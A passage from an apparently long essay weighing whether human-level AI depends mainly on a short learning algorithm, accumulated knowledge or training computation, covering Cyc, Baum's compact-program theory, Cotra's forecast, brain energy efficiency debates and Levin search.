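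Reasoning with this knowledge turned out to need many specialized methods. Cyc had one general method, a theorem prover that could in principle draw any conclusion that followed from a set of statements, but it was extremely slow. The staff added faster methods for particular kinds of problems, such as balancing chemical equations or working out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached the general prover and run out of time, so the team switched it off. This fits Minsky's view well, but it shows only that one general method failed. Advocates of a short program also expect it to learn from experience, which Cyc's prover didn't do.

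### What came of Cyc

Liu, in *Cyc*, reports that the project took about 40 years, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and grew to 30 million rules. That is about seven rules per hour of work. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever achieved general intelligence. It did find commercial uses, such as a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies, described in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of building such a resource persists. But Cyc never began to learn for itself on the scale that Lenat had predicted.

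Hanson had defended Cyc in a 2008 post titled "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky called its contents "fake knowledge" and, as a test, proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random string of letters to see what it could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count, he thought, but would contain no knowledge of the real world. In his view, intelligence depends mostly on the brain's hidden algorithms, and a store of sentences without them is just a tape recorder. Hanson replied that a person would fail the test too, since nobody can hold a conversation if random strings replace every word they say or hear.

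Language models have weakened Yudkowsky's test. Each word or piece of a word reaches the network as an arbitrary number, and a network that trains only on text learns about horses entirely from how the number for "horse" occurs among the others. So Cyc's problem can't simply have been that its symbols were arbitrary. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Too little content is quite plausible. If one rule holds as much as ten words of text, Cyc's 30 million rules are equivalent to 300 million words. Recent language models train on trillions of words, about ten thousand times as many.

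### Baum's compact program

Baum asks why people can learn so much from so little experience. He starts with a result from learning theory, which is that a short program that fits many examples will probably fit new ones as well. This is because there are relatively few short programs. Only about 10^30 are 100 bits long. A program that is wrong at least a tenth of the time has a chance of at most 0.9^1000, or about 10^-46, of getting 1,000 random examples right. The chance that any of the 10^30 programs does so by luck is therefore below 10^-15. So if a 100-bit program gets all 1,000 examples right, it is almost certainly wrong less than a tenth of the time. There would be no such guarantee for a 10,000-bit program, because there are far too many programs of that length.

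Baum (2004), in *What is Thought?*, extends this to the whole mind. He conjectures that understanding arises when a compact program behaves effectively in the world, because so little code can do so much only by exploiting the world's structure. Such a program has to consist of modules that correspond to real concepts, and to reuse them in many situations. Baum thinks this program is in our DNA. The genome is like source code, and the brain is like the much larger program that a computer produces from it.

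On this theory, a child learns quickly because the genome has already excluded most of the possibilities. Learning a word means attaching a label to a module that the brain already has or is strongly biased to develop. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, found the idea obvious after having children, who seemed to him specialized for learning about faces, numbers and language. Baum also credits culture, and here he agrees with Hanson. He attributes most of the difference between people and apes to the many new modules that people have discovered and passed on through language.

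Laakso, in a review of Baum's *What Is Thought?*, doubts that compression has much to do with understanding. The file-compression program WinZip makes files smaller, but nobody thinks it understands them, and Laakso asks why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things more tightly should be any different. That was a good question in 2004. Language models have since given Baum some support, because training a model to predict the next word is mathematically the same as training it to encode text in fewer bits. They are in effect SuperWinZips that can answer questions about what they compress. But GPT-3's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes, tens of thousands of times the 10 megabytes that Baum estimates for the useful part of the genome, so a system apparently doesn't have to be compact in Baum's sense to generalize well.

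Laakso also disputes Baum's claim that linguists agree on an innate ability to learn language. Baum's evidence includes groups of children who created a full language from their parents' pidgin, a makeshift mixture of languages, which groups of adults can't do. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, accepted much of this argument and expected that a system would need to learn words while interacting with a world to reach human-level language. Language models have since become fluent mostly from text, without any evolved language modules. This counts against the claim that such modules are necessary, but not against Baum's explanation of how children learn language, because children hear far fewer words than a model is trained on.

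### Why the search might be expensive

If the program is compact, why not just look for it? Palermo quotes Baum's answer at length. The simplest search tries every program in order of length, and that soon becomes impossible, since there are already about 10^30 programs of 100 bits. (The quotation has 10^33, which seems to be a slip.) Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long. Even a far cleverer search, which looked at only n^4 candidates to find the best program of n bits, would have to look at

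(8×10^7)^4 ≈ 4×10^31

candidates. Evolution could have managed that, by Baum's very rough count of 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings, but engineers can't. Even if each candidate took only one operation to test, the search would need 16 million times the computation that Google used to train PaLM.

Baum thinks evolution works by hill climbing rather than by testing candidates blindly. It makes a small change to something that already works and keeps the change if it helps. Evolution also got better at this over time. Once a gene existed that in effect means "build an eye here", mutations could rearrange whole working parts instead of single letters of DNA. Baum thinks evolution needed billions of years to reach that stage, and that ordinary neural-network training can't do anything similar because it adjusts only the network's parameters, not the learning procedure.

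Baum's own experiments gave mixed results, according to *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004). He tried to evolve programs that could stack colored blocks in a given order. In one experiment he let the better programs "mate" over millions of generations, and nothing intelligent evolved. In another he created an economy of 1,000 simple agents that bid against each other for the right to make the next move, with a large payment for the agent that finished the stack. After a few hundred thousand examples, the agents could solve problems with hundreds of blocks. But Baum had given them a function that counted how many blocks were already in the right place. When he tried Rubik's cube without that kind of help, the results were unimpressive.

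Hsu concludes that most estimates include the computation needed to simulate a brain but omit the computation needed to evolve one. He also warns that a short description may be useless in practice. The basic laws of particle physics fit on a sheet of paper, but nobody designs a jet with them because the calculations would take far too long. Evolution had to find a program that was both short and fast enough to keep an animal alive.

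The numbers in Baum's argument are much less solid than the idea behind it. His n^4 is a hypothetical, not a measurement of how hard the search is, and each change of one in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 80 million. With n^3 the search would take 5×10^23 candidates, and with n^5 about 3×10^39. Engineers also don't need to find the particular program in human DNA, much of which builds livers and bones, because any program that learns well enough will do.

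Researchers also have better ways to search than evolution did. Evolution gets very little information from each creature, because a mutation either reaches the next generation or doesn't. Neural-network training uses each batch of examples to calculate which way to adjust billions of parameters. The training procedure stays fixed during a run, as Baum says, but people redesign it between runs, and they can use insight where evolution had only mutation. Baum ended his book by predicting that better methods, human help in getting started and faster computers could well produce thinking machines. His argument is a good one against blind search, but much weaker against search by researchers who already know roughly what they're looking for. In 2009, Hsu guessed that machine learning guided by large numbers of paid online workers might be the way around the problem. AI companies now use such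 workers to rate their models' answers.

### What language models show about content

Language models acquired the kind of common sense that Lenat wanted for Cyc without anyone entering it as rules. Earlier language software relied on rules that linguists helped write, while GPT-3 and its successors use a generic architecture and vast amounts of data, as Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* points out. This success is the best reply to Lenat's version of the content view. According to a comment on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said in 2008 that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. The commenter didn't take that for granted, and another reader had already asked whether an AI might skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web.

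But Wikipedia and the open web are content that people wrote. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay on the old debate, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc and with Hanson on computation, because Yudkowsky had thought a 2008 home computer would be enough for a human-level mind. It leaves the importance of human content undecided but leans slightly towards Hanson. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model, for example, credits more people for work on the data than on the architecture.

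Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, as evidence for his side, because it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson called this very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a more complicated game with hidden information, did start from human games. Yudkowsky also says that GPT-3 is simpler and more general than even he had argued such systems could be, and that Hanson didn't expect anything like it. The 2023 essay found no clear prediction of this by Yudkowsky in the debate. Still, one simple network that writes poems and computer code is hard to reconcile with Hanson's many specialized tools.

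I think Hanson was right that a capable system would need a huge amount of knowledge, and Yudkowsky was right that a general method could acquire it. The success of language models supports both claims. The same training code would produce nothing useful without the text, and 40 years of Cyc suggest that knowledge isn't much use without a good learner. Yudkowsky's point matters more for the length of the program, because it means that the part engineers have to write can be short.

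It remains unclear how far such a learner could get without the text. A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that content was more important than Yudkowsky thought, since the leading systems mostly imitated human experts and created little new knowledge. Systems now create new knowledge less rarely, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But that proof draws on decades of earlier number theory, and Claude learned mathematics from human writing. Outside closed worlds like Go, nobody has yet trained a system to near human-level ability without human content.

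Hanson's view of large insights has changed little. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Language models do improve many abilities at once, but they are hardly a long-kept secret, since Google published the Transformer design in 2017 and competitors around the world now build on it.

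## The case that ability is bought with computation and brains are near the limit

Cyc is an extreme case of building human knowledge into a program, a habit that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), criticized in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, researchers put their own knowledge into programs, which helped for a while, and then someone overtook them with a general method, either search or learning, that used far more computation. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching very deeply. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while a programmer's knowledge of chess stays about the same.

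A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) reads Sutton as saying that insights that make use of more computation beat insights that people hard-code. This is more accurate than the reading people sometimes give, that algorithms don't matter. Sutton also thought the contents of a mind are hopelessly complicated, so programmers should write only the method that discovers them. On this view the code can be short, and nearly all the resources go into running it.

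### Ability as a function of training computation

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who also criticized Byrnes's hardware estimates, argues that intelligence is easy to program and very expensive to train. He thinks evolution found the basic method several times, and that AI researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s. The method is a flexible network that approximately weighs many possible models of the world against the evidence. As long as nothing in the design gets in the way, ability depends on the total computation spent on training,

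P = C × T,

where C is the computation per cycle and T is the number of cycles.

In 2022 Cannell used this to rank eight brains or parts of brains alongside nine neural networks. He estimates that a roundworm's brain performs about 10^11 operations in a lifetime, a honey bee's 10^17, a raven's 2×10^22 and a human's 10^25. GPT-3's training took 3×10^23, which puts it between the raven and the human. The order looks sensible, but some of the comparisons are judgment calls. Cannell places a network that plays Minecraft between a cat and a raven, and it's hard to say what evidence would show that this is wrong.

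His list also includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They performed about 5×10^28 operations, thousands of times more than a human brain, and learned nothing. So the model applies only to programs that are already good at learning. People who hold the short-program view can accept it and still deny that today's programs are good enough.

Cannell also answers Yudkowsky's comparison between people and apes. The human brain is about three times larger than an ape's and learns for about three times as long before adulthood. With minor adjustments, that makes about ten times as much training, which Cannell thinks was enough to produce language. After that, people could learn from each other's thoughts as well as from their own experience. He agrees with Byrnes that the cortex is a general learning system, but he thinks researchers already have something close to its learning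 method.

The model implied human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, a period that has only just begun. In 2023 Cannell expected it to take about 10^25 FLOP of training computation, his estimate for GPT-4. GPT-4 fell short of human ability, and he suspects that memory is part of the reason. Graphics chips calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, while a synapse stores a number and computes with it in the same place. He estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 memory operations while growing up, compared with about 10^22 in GPT-4's training. He may be right, but counting memory operations adds a second quantity to the model, which was attractive mainly because it needed only one.

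### Does better hardware matter more than better software?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that forecasters should pay most attention to computation because it has changed the most. The computation available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. More computation also makes researchers more productive by letting them run more experiments.

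Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, doubted that old programs could match new ones with any reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy's examples were a traditional game-search program against AlphaGo and a 1960s-style chatbot against GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range in which extra computation helps, and that it helps very little beyond that. In Xu's model, new algorithms matter mostly because they extend the range.

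Paul Christiano estimated how much hardware and software each contributed to progress in chess by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a version of Stockfish from about twenty years later. The newer software could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the old software's computation well over 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore looks much more important for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 level, because Fritz's algorithm basically can't be scaled up that far.

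### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report used the computation view to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020, then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly computation would get cheaper and how much more companies would spend on it. In her model, transformative AI becomes likely once a developer can afford the computation needed to train it.

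The amount of computation needed was the hardest part to estimate, so Cotra averaged several guesses, ranging from the computation in one brain's lifetime to that in all of evolution. She gave most of the weight to guesses based on training a neural network about as large as a brain. The computation this training takes depends on how far ahead the system has to plan. If it must act for weeks before finding out whether it did well, each lesson takes much more computation than if it finds out within seconds. *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

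Yudkowsky objected that brains and machines use computation differently, so what a brain uses is no guide to what a machine needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when human-level AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens in 1988 with an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expects strong AI around 2010. Commenters called this unfair. The real Moravec had predicted that a humanlike computer, which he thought needed 10 trillion operations a second, would be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. An RTX 4090 performs eight times that many operations a second, so the hardware arrived roughly on time, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

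Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's forecast estimates when one expensive way of building AI becomes affordable, and doesn't assume that AI will be built that way. If someone finds a cheaper way first, AI arrives sooner, so he treated the forecast as a loose upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky had already questioned this in his essay, because an expensive method gives an upper limit only if it works. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra proposed, would stop improving at around the level of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, probably would work.

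Karnofsky has done better on that point so far. Language models have far surpassed GPT-4 and are still based on the same design, although developers have changed the training so much that nobody has really tested the "exact" version. But Cotra herself recommended reading her numbers as a rough central estimate, neither cautious nor aggressive, and they look much too late when read that way.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review, traces the problem to growth rates. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. (Confusingly, 3.6 is also the measured growth in physical computation alone.) Over several years, that makes an enormous difference. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take

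12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, those lead to 2042 and 2032. The full models let the rates change over time but give similar answers. Davidson's median was 2043. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computation quite well. Her main mistake was to assume that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually roughly tripled each year. That accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in total growth, measured in orders of magnitude. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't measure their progress on it directly. According to Alexander,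 later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like image recognition at the 2012 level. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

The rest of the model mattered surprisingly little. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest guesses about the computation needed roughly cancel out, so using only the estimate for a brain-sized network that plans hours or days ahead barely changes the result. He also credits Yudkowsky with a sound general argument that AI would come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would work quickly, as it did, or researchers would find something better.

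This is a mixed result for the computation view. Progress was steady and mostly measurable, as Cotra expected. But if the code mattered little, a bad guess about algorithms shouldn't have ruined the forecast. Hardware contributed a 3.6-fold gain a year and software a 3.0-fold gain, so their contributions were almost equal. Shulman could reply that many of the software gains depended on having more hardware for experiments, and we can't tell from the growth rates alone whether he would be right. The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, and Alexander points out that it matches current opinion, which is weaker evidence than matching what happens.

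### The Landauer limit

Even if progress has been steady, a sudden jump might be possible if brains and computers are both very inefficient. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal.

He is comparing the brain with the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, under which erasing one bit costs at least

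E = k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3×10^20 erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into arithmetic operations. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases eight bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. Rounding to ten erasures per FLOP gives

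(3×10^20 erasures per joule) / (10 erasures per FLOP) = 3×10^19 FLOP per joule.

Chips in March 2025 managed about 10^13, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude less. (Carlsmith's limit of 7×10^21 FLOP/s for a 20-watt computer assumes one erasure per FLOP. With ten, it falls to about 7×10^20.)

| | FLOP per joule | Improvement left before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in early 2025 | 10^13 | 3,000,000-fold |
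| Brain, if it performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts | 5×10^13 | 600,000-fold |
| Present chip technology, fully developed | 2×10^15 | 15,000-fold |
| Landauer limit | 3×10^19 | none |

The figure for the brain is close to Yudkowsky's half a million, but Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation makes the figure uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction. The figure for fully developed chips uses Epoch AI's estimate, cited by Forethought, that present technology could improve about 200-fold. Getting much closer to the limit would take a different kind of hardware.

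Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the limit requires for ordinary computing. It is unclear whether anyone can build a useful one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists consider the idea a non-starter. In 2023, Cannell described the field as roughly one researcher and some graduate students.

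### Cannell's argument that the brain is efficient

Cannell accepts Landauer's formula but thinks no practical computer gets close to it. The minimum energy is too small for a reliable switch, he says, because random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. He gives the chance of an error as

α = e^(−E/k_B T),

where E is the energy of the bit. At 0.1 electronvolts, about five times Landauer's minimum, a switch fails roughly one time in a hundred. For reliable computing, Cannell uses about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the minimum.

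Next he estimates the energy a synapse needs, comparing it to a device that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored number. The brain does this with an analog signal of many charged particles. Because their number fluctuates randomly, a signal with β bits of precision needs about 2^(2β) particles, or about 65,000 for eight bits. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10^-15 joules, and a brain that performs 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second needs 0.1 to 1 watt.

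The brain also has about a billion meters of wiring. Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiny pieces, each a nanometer long, that pass a bit along and lose some energy each time. At 10 bits a second and 10^-19 joules per nanometer, the total is

10 × 10^18 × 10^-19 = 1 watt.

By this estimate, the brain needs at least a watt or two, and Cannell thinks it uses about 10 watts for computation. Its energy efficiency could therefore improve by perhaps a factor of ten, rather than Yudkowsky's half a million.

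### Do synapses and wires really need that much energy?

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes every step. Storing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only Landauer's minimum has to turn into heat. Cannell replied that conventional computers don't recover the energy, and that engineers who study the limits of ordinary chips also assume about 1 electronvolt.

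DaemonicSigil also points out that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's synapse. But Cannell says a real digital multiplier has roughly 10,000 switches joined by 100,000 short pieces of wire. If each piece of wire loses 0.1 electronvolts, the digital version uses at least as much energy as the synapse.

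Much therefore depends on the wires, where Cannell's case is weakest. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy.

Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, makes a more practical version of this objection in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire can carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that's much easier. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the waste is

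(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000-fold,

or nearly six orders of magnitude. Engineers could avoid it with microscopic voltage converters next to each transistor, or with switches that work at lower voltages. Some of these exist as laboratory demonstrations, but Byrnes isn't expecting them in commercial chips any time soon.

Byrnes also rejects the idea that a wire copies a bit from one piece to the next, because the voltage rises almost at once along the whole length of a wire a tenth of a millimeter long. Cannell was encouraged that his formula roughly predicts the losses in real chips. Byrnes gets a similar number from ordinary electronics by assuming that chips keep using 500 millivolts, so the match doesn't show that Cannell has found a fundamental limit.

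A synapse releases around 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then has to collect them again, and Yudkowsky couldn't see how this could be anywhere near the most efficient method. Cannell said that a synapse also stores its number and adjusts it during learning, which takes more precision than passing on a signal. Yudkowsky didn't think that explained why it needed so many molecules.

The physicists Carlsmith consulted were also divided. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes near Landauer's limit, and says that some cells use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Wolpert presumes that evolution has made the brain very energy-efficient, because it uses so much energy. Both could be right, because evolution could only select among designs that living cells can build, and even the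 most efficient of these may be far from Landauer's limit.

The dispute led to a contest, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Its organizer, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had given a talk on Cannell's ideas and at first found DaemonicSigil's criticism unconvincing. By the end he was much more skeptical of Cannell. He thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible.

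Cannell agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", which is a much weaker but more defensible claim. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he calculates that a brain a million times more efficient would have only about 1 electronvolt for each synaptic operation, which he thinks is too little for any computer engineers know how to build. If Epoch AI's 200-fold estimate is right, ordinary chips have limited room to improve, but they could still become about 40 times more efficient than the brain, based on the table above. However, the table leaves out the energy chips use to fetch numbers from memory.

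Whether brains are near the limit of energy efficiency may not matter much in practice. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell agreed that the supply of chips was a much tighter limit than the supply of electricity.

### Energy per operation and ability per operation

Even if Cannell is right that a synaptic operation can't use much less energy, thinking may not require as many synaptic operations as the brain uses. The brain of a person who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules. A chip that performs 10^13 FLOP per joule uses about 10^-13 joules for one multiplication, some 10^16 times less. Cannell accepts this example but says his claim is about abilities that evolution selected for, such as vision. Science and programming are much newer than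 vision, so it isn't obvious whether his claim covers them.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, separates the two kinds of efficiency in a formula. The power needed per unit of intelligence, Φ, satisfies

Φ ≥ cF / (ατ),

where c is Landauer's minimum energy per bit, F is how far the hardware exceeds that minimum, α is the intelligence gained per irreversible operation and τ is the time taken. Better hardware can reduce F to 1 at best. After that, only a larger α helps, and the formula sets no upper limit on α. Perrier doesn't estimate α either, so this only shows where the disagreement is.

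Cannell uses a similar breakdown in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, multiplying intelligence per FLOP by FLOP per joule and by the energy available. He thinks intelligence per FLOP has little room to jump because evolution reached similar brain designs in several separate lineages, and AI researchers then arrived at neural networks too. He also compares AI to video games, where programmers quickly learned to get the most out of each new console, and nobody, however clever, could make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari.

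The chess results suggest that programmers don't always use up what the hardware can do as quickly as Cannell thinks. Fritz was the best program in the world in 1995, yet later programmers found a way to play as well with a fiftieth of the computation. That improvement took about two decades, so it does support his view that sudden jumps are rare.

Cannell's other evidence is that people can recognize a complicated scene within a few tenths of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps from one group of neurons to the next. He concludes that the brain uses close to the minimum number of steps. But using few steps can require more computation in total. One commenter gave the example of a programmer who must calculate a sine in two clock cycles and so needs an enormous table of stored answers, but who would need no table with 200 cycles. Neurons are about a million times slower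 than transistors, so methods that need thousands of steps in a row may never have had a chance to evolve. Cannell replied that doing one step at a time wastes most of a chip, which is why AI hardware has become more parallel.

He admits his case about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware. The software case relies partly on his having predicted the success of large neural networks. Forethought expects more room for improvement in software than in chips.

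Cannell also has an argument against sudden gains that doesn't depend on the brain's energy use. An AI that redesigns itself has to train the new version. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. If human-level training takes 10^26 FLOP and each further level takes ten times as much, all of those chips together would need more than a week to train the next level. There are more chips now, but the argument's bigger weakness is that it assumes the algorithm stays about the same. A 10^26-FLOP training run takes about 28 hours on Cannell's million chips, but would take less than two minutes with an algorithm that needed 1,000 times less computation.

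## What has been proved about short universal programs

Byrnes and Cannell both estimate what it takes to run a human-level program in a reasonable time. Without a time limit, it's easy to show that a short program could reach human level. The short program lists all possible programs, shortest first, runs each on a test of human-level ability, and stops when one passes. Some programs never finish, so it runs them a few steps at a time, in rotation. If a computer can do what a brain does, some program on the list will pass. The search takes only a few lines of code, however long the program that passes is.

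Unlimited time doesn't help anyone write the test, though. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, because the rules specify exactly what counts as winning, but nobody has specified driving a car or surviving in nature as exactly. The test is part of the program, so a long test makes the whole program long. The test also has to be more than a fixed list of questions, since the search might then end at a program that merely stores the answers.

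### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a more careful way to divide up the time. Hutter introduces it with the case of someone who has two algorithms for a problem and doesn't know which is faster. Running both at half speed and taking the first answer costs at most twice as much as running the faster one alone. With infinitely many programs, equal shares would leave nothing for any of them, so Levin gives a program of ℓ bits a share of 2^-ℓ. A 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. (The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which programmers can arrange by having each program mark its own end.)

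Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that runs the programs one after another:

1. Set the budget T to 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ T bits, shortest first, giving a program of ℓ bits T × 2^-ℓ steps.
3. Check each answer, and stop if one is right.
4. Otherwise double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program of ℓ bits needs t steps to find the right answer, including the time to check it. The search succeeds, at the latest, in the first round where T × 2^-ℓ is at least t. Because T doubles each time, T is then less than 2 × 2^ℓ × t, and all the rounds together take less than 2T steps. So

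total time < 4 × 2^ℓ × t.

People usually drop the 4, since 2^ℓ is so much larger, and give the bound as 2^ℓ × t.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If a fast method for factoring large numbers exists, Levin search is just as fast apart from a constant factor, even if nobody ever discovers the method. But the answers have to be quick to check. Checking a factorization takes one multiplication, but there is no comparably quick check for a review of a paper, which Carlsmith's tasks for a human-level system included, with a limit of a week. When chance is involved, the same program can take a different number of steps on each run, and *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) gives a modified search for such cases.

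### Seventeen bytes

To see how far a blind search could get with the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, convert that number to a power of two:

41 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 136, so 10^41 ≈ 2^136.

Even if every program ran in a single step, the search would reach only programs of about 136 bits, or 17 bytes. The instruction `print("01"*1000000)` has 19 characters, so it would be too long to reach. A thousand times more computation would add about 10 bits, little more than one character.

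A program that learns to human level takes far more than one step. If it takes 10^24 steps, the lifetime anchor, the budget covers only 10^17 times that number, or about 2^56 times. This limits the program to about 56 bits, or seven characters.

These lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter instruction for training a neural network, a useful learning program might well fit in a few characters. A commenter on the forum essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests this as a way to overcome the huge constants of universal algorithms, "provided you know what programming language to use". But choosing the right language requires much of the knowledge that the search was supposed to find.

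Evolution produced genomes far longer than 17 bytes, so it can't have found them by blind search, and Baum never thought it did. The example shows only that nobody could find a human-level program by trying every program, unless the one they sought were extremely short. It doesn't establish how short the shortest such program is.

A search takes far fewer steps if it can reuse what it has already found. Chedid describes a 1985 proposal by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this field, in which new programs can refer to stored solutions of earlier problems. With 1,024 stored solutions, each reference takes 10 bits, so a program that combines eight of them takes about 80 bits, even if the solutions are thousands of bits long. The search then takes roughly 2^80 steps instead of 2 to the power of several thousand. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) describes a modern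 descendant in which the user supplies a policy to guide the search, and the guaranteed number of steps depends on how good the policy is.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove how much past experience can help. With a reliable way to check answers, a system needs no training to succeed eventually, because it could prove a theorem by trying every possible proof. Training saves time, and the most it can save is

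log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D),

where I(h : D) is the number of bits of information that the training data D share with the solution h. If they share 100 bits, training can make the search 2^100 times faster, or about 10^30.

The speed-up is also limited. Its logarithm can't exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generated the data, so data from a simple source can't help much. Achille and Soatto note that AI systems have kept improving with more data, and infer that the process behind human data must be enormously complex. That favors the knowledge view, although slow learning from a simpler source could produce similar improvement for a long time.

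### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Levin search needs answers that it can check, but much of intelligence consists of predicting what nobody can check yet. Solomonoff worked out in 1964 how to do this with unlimited computation, by treating every program as a possible explanation of the data. If x is the data so far, as a string of bits, then

M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). After a long run of 010101, most of the weight belongs to short programs that keep alternating, so Solomonoff's method predicts that the alternation will continue.

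*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that this method of prediction, which is in effect a weighted mixture of many predictors, never does much worse than any of them. If a predictor has weight w, the mixture's total loss in bits exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w). A predictor with a 1,000-bit program has a weight of roughly 2^-1000, so its total loss can be at most about 1,000 bits lower than the mixture's, even over a trillion predictions.

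No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever output x. Sterkenburg cites a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable method can learn to predict every computable pattern, so a better design could not have avoided the problem.

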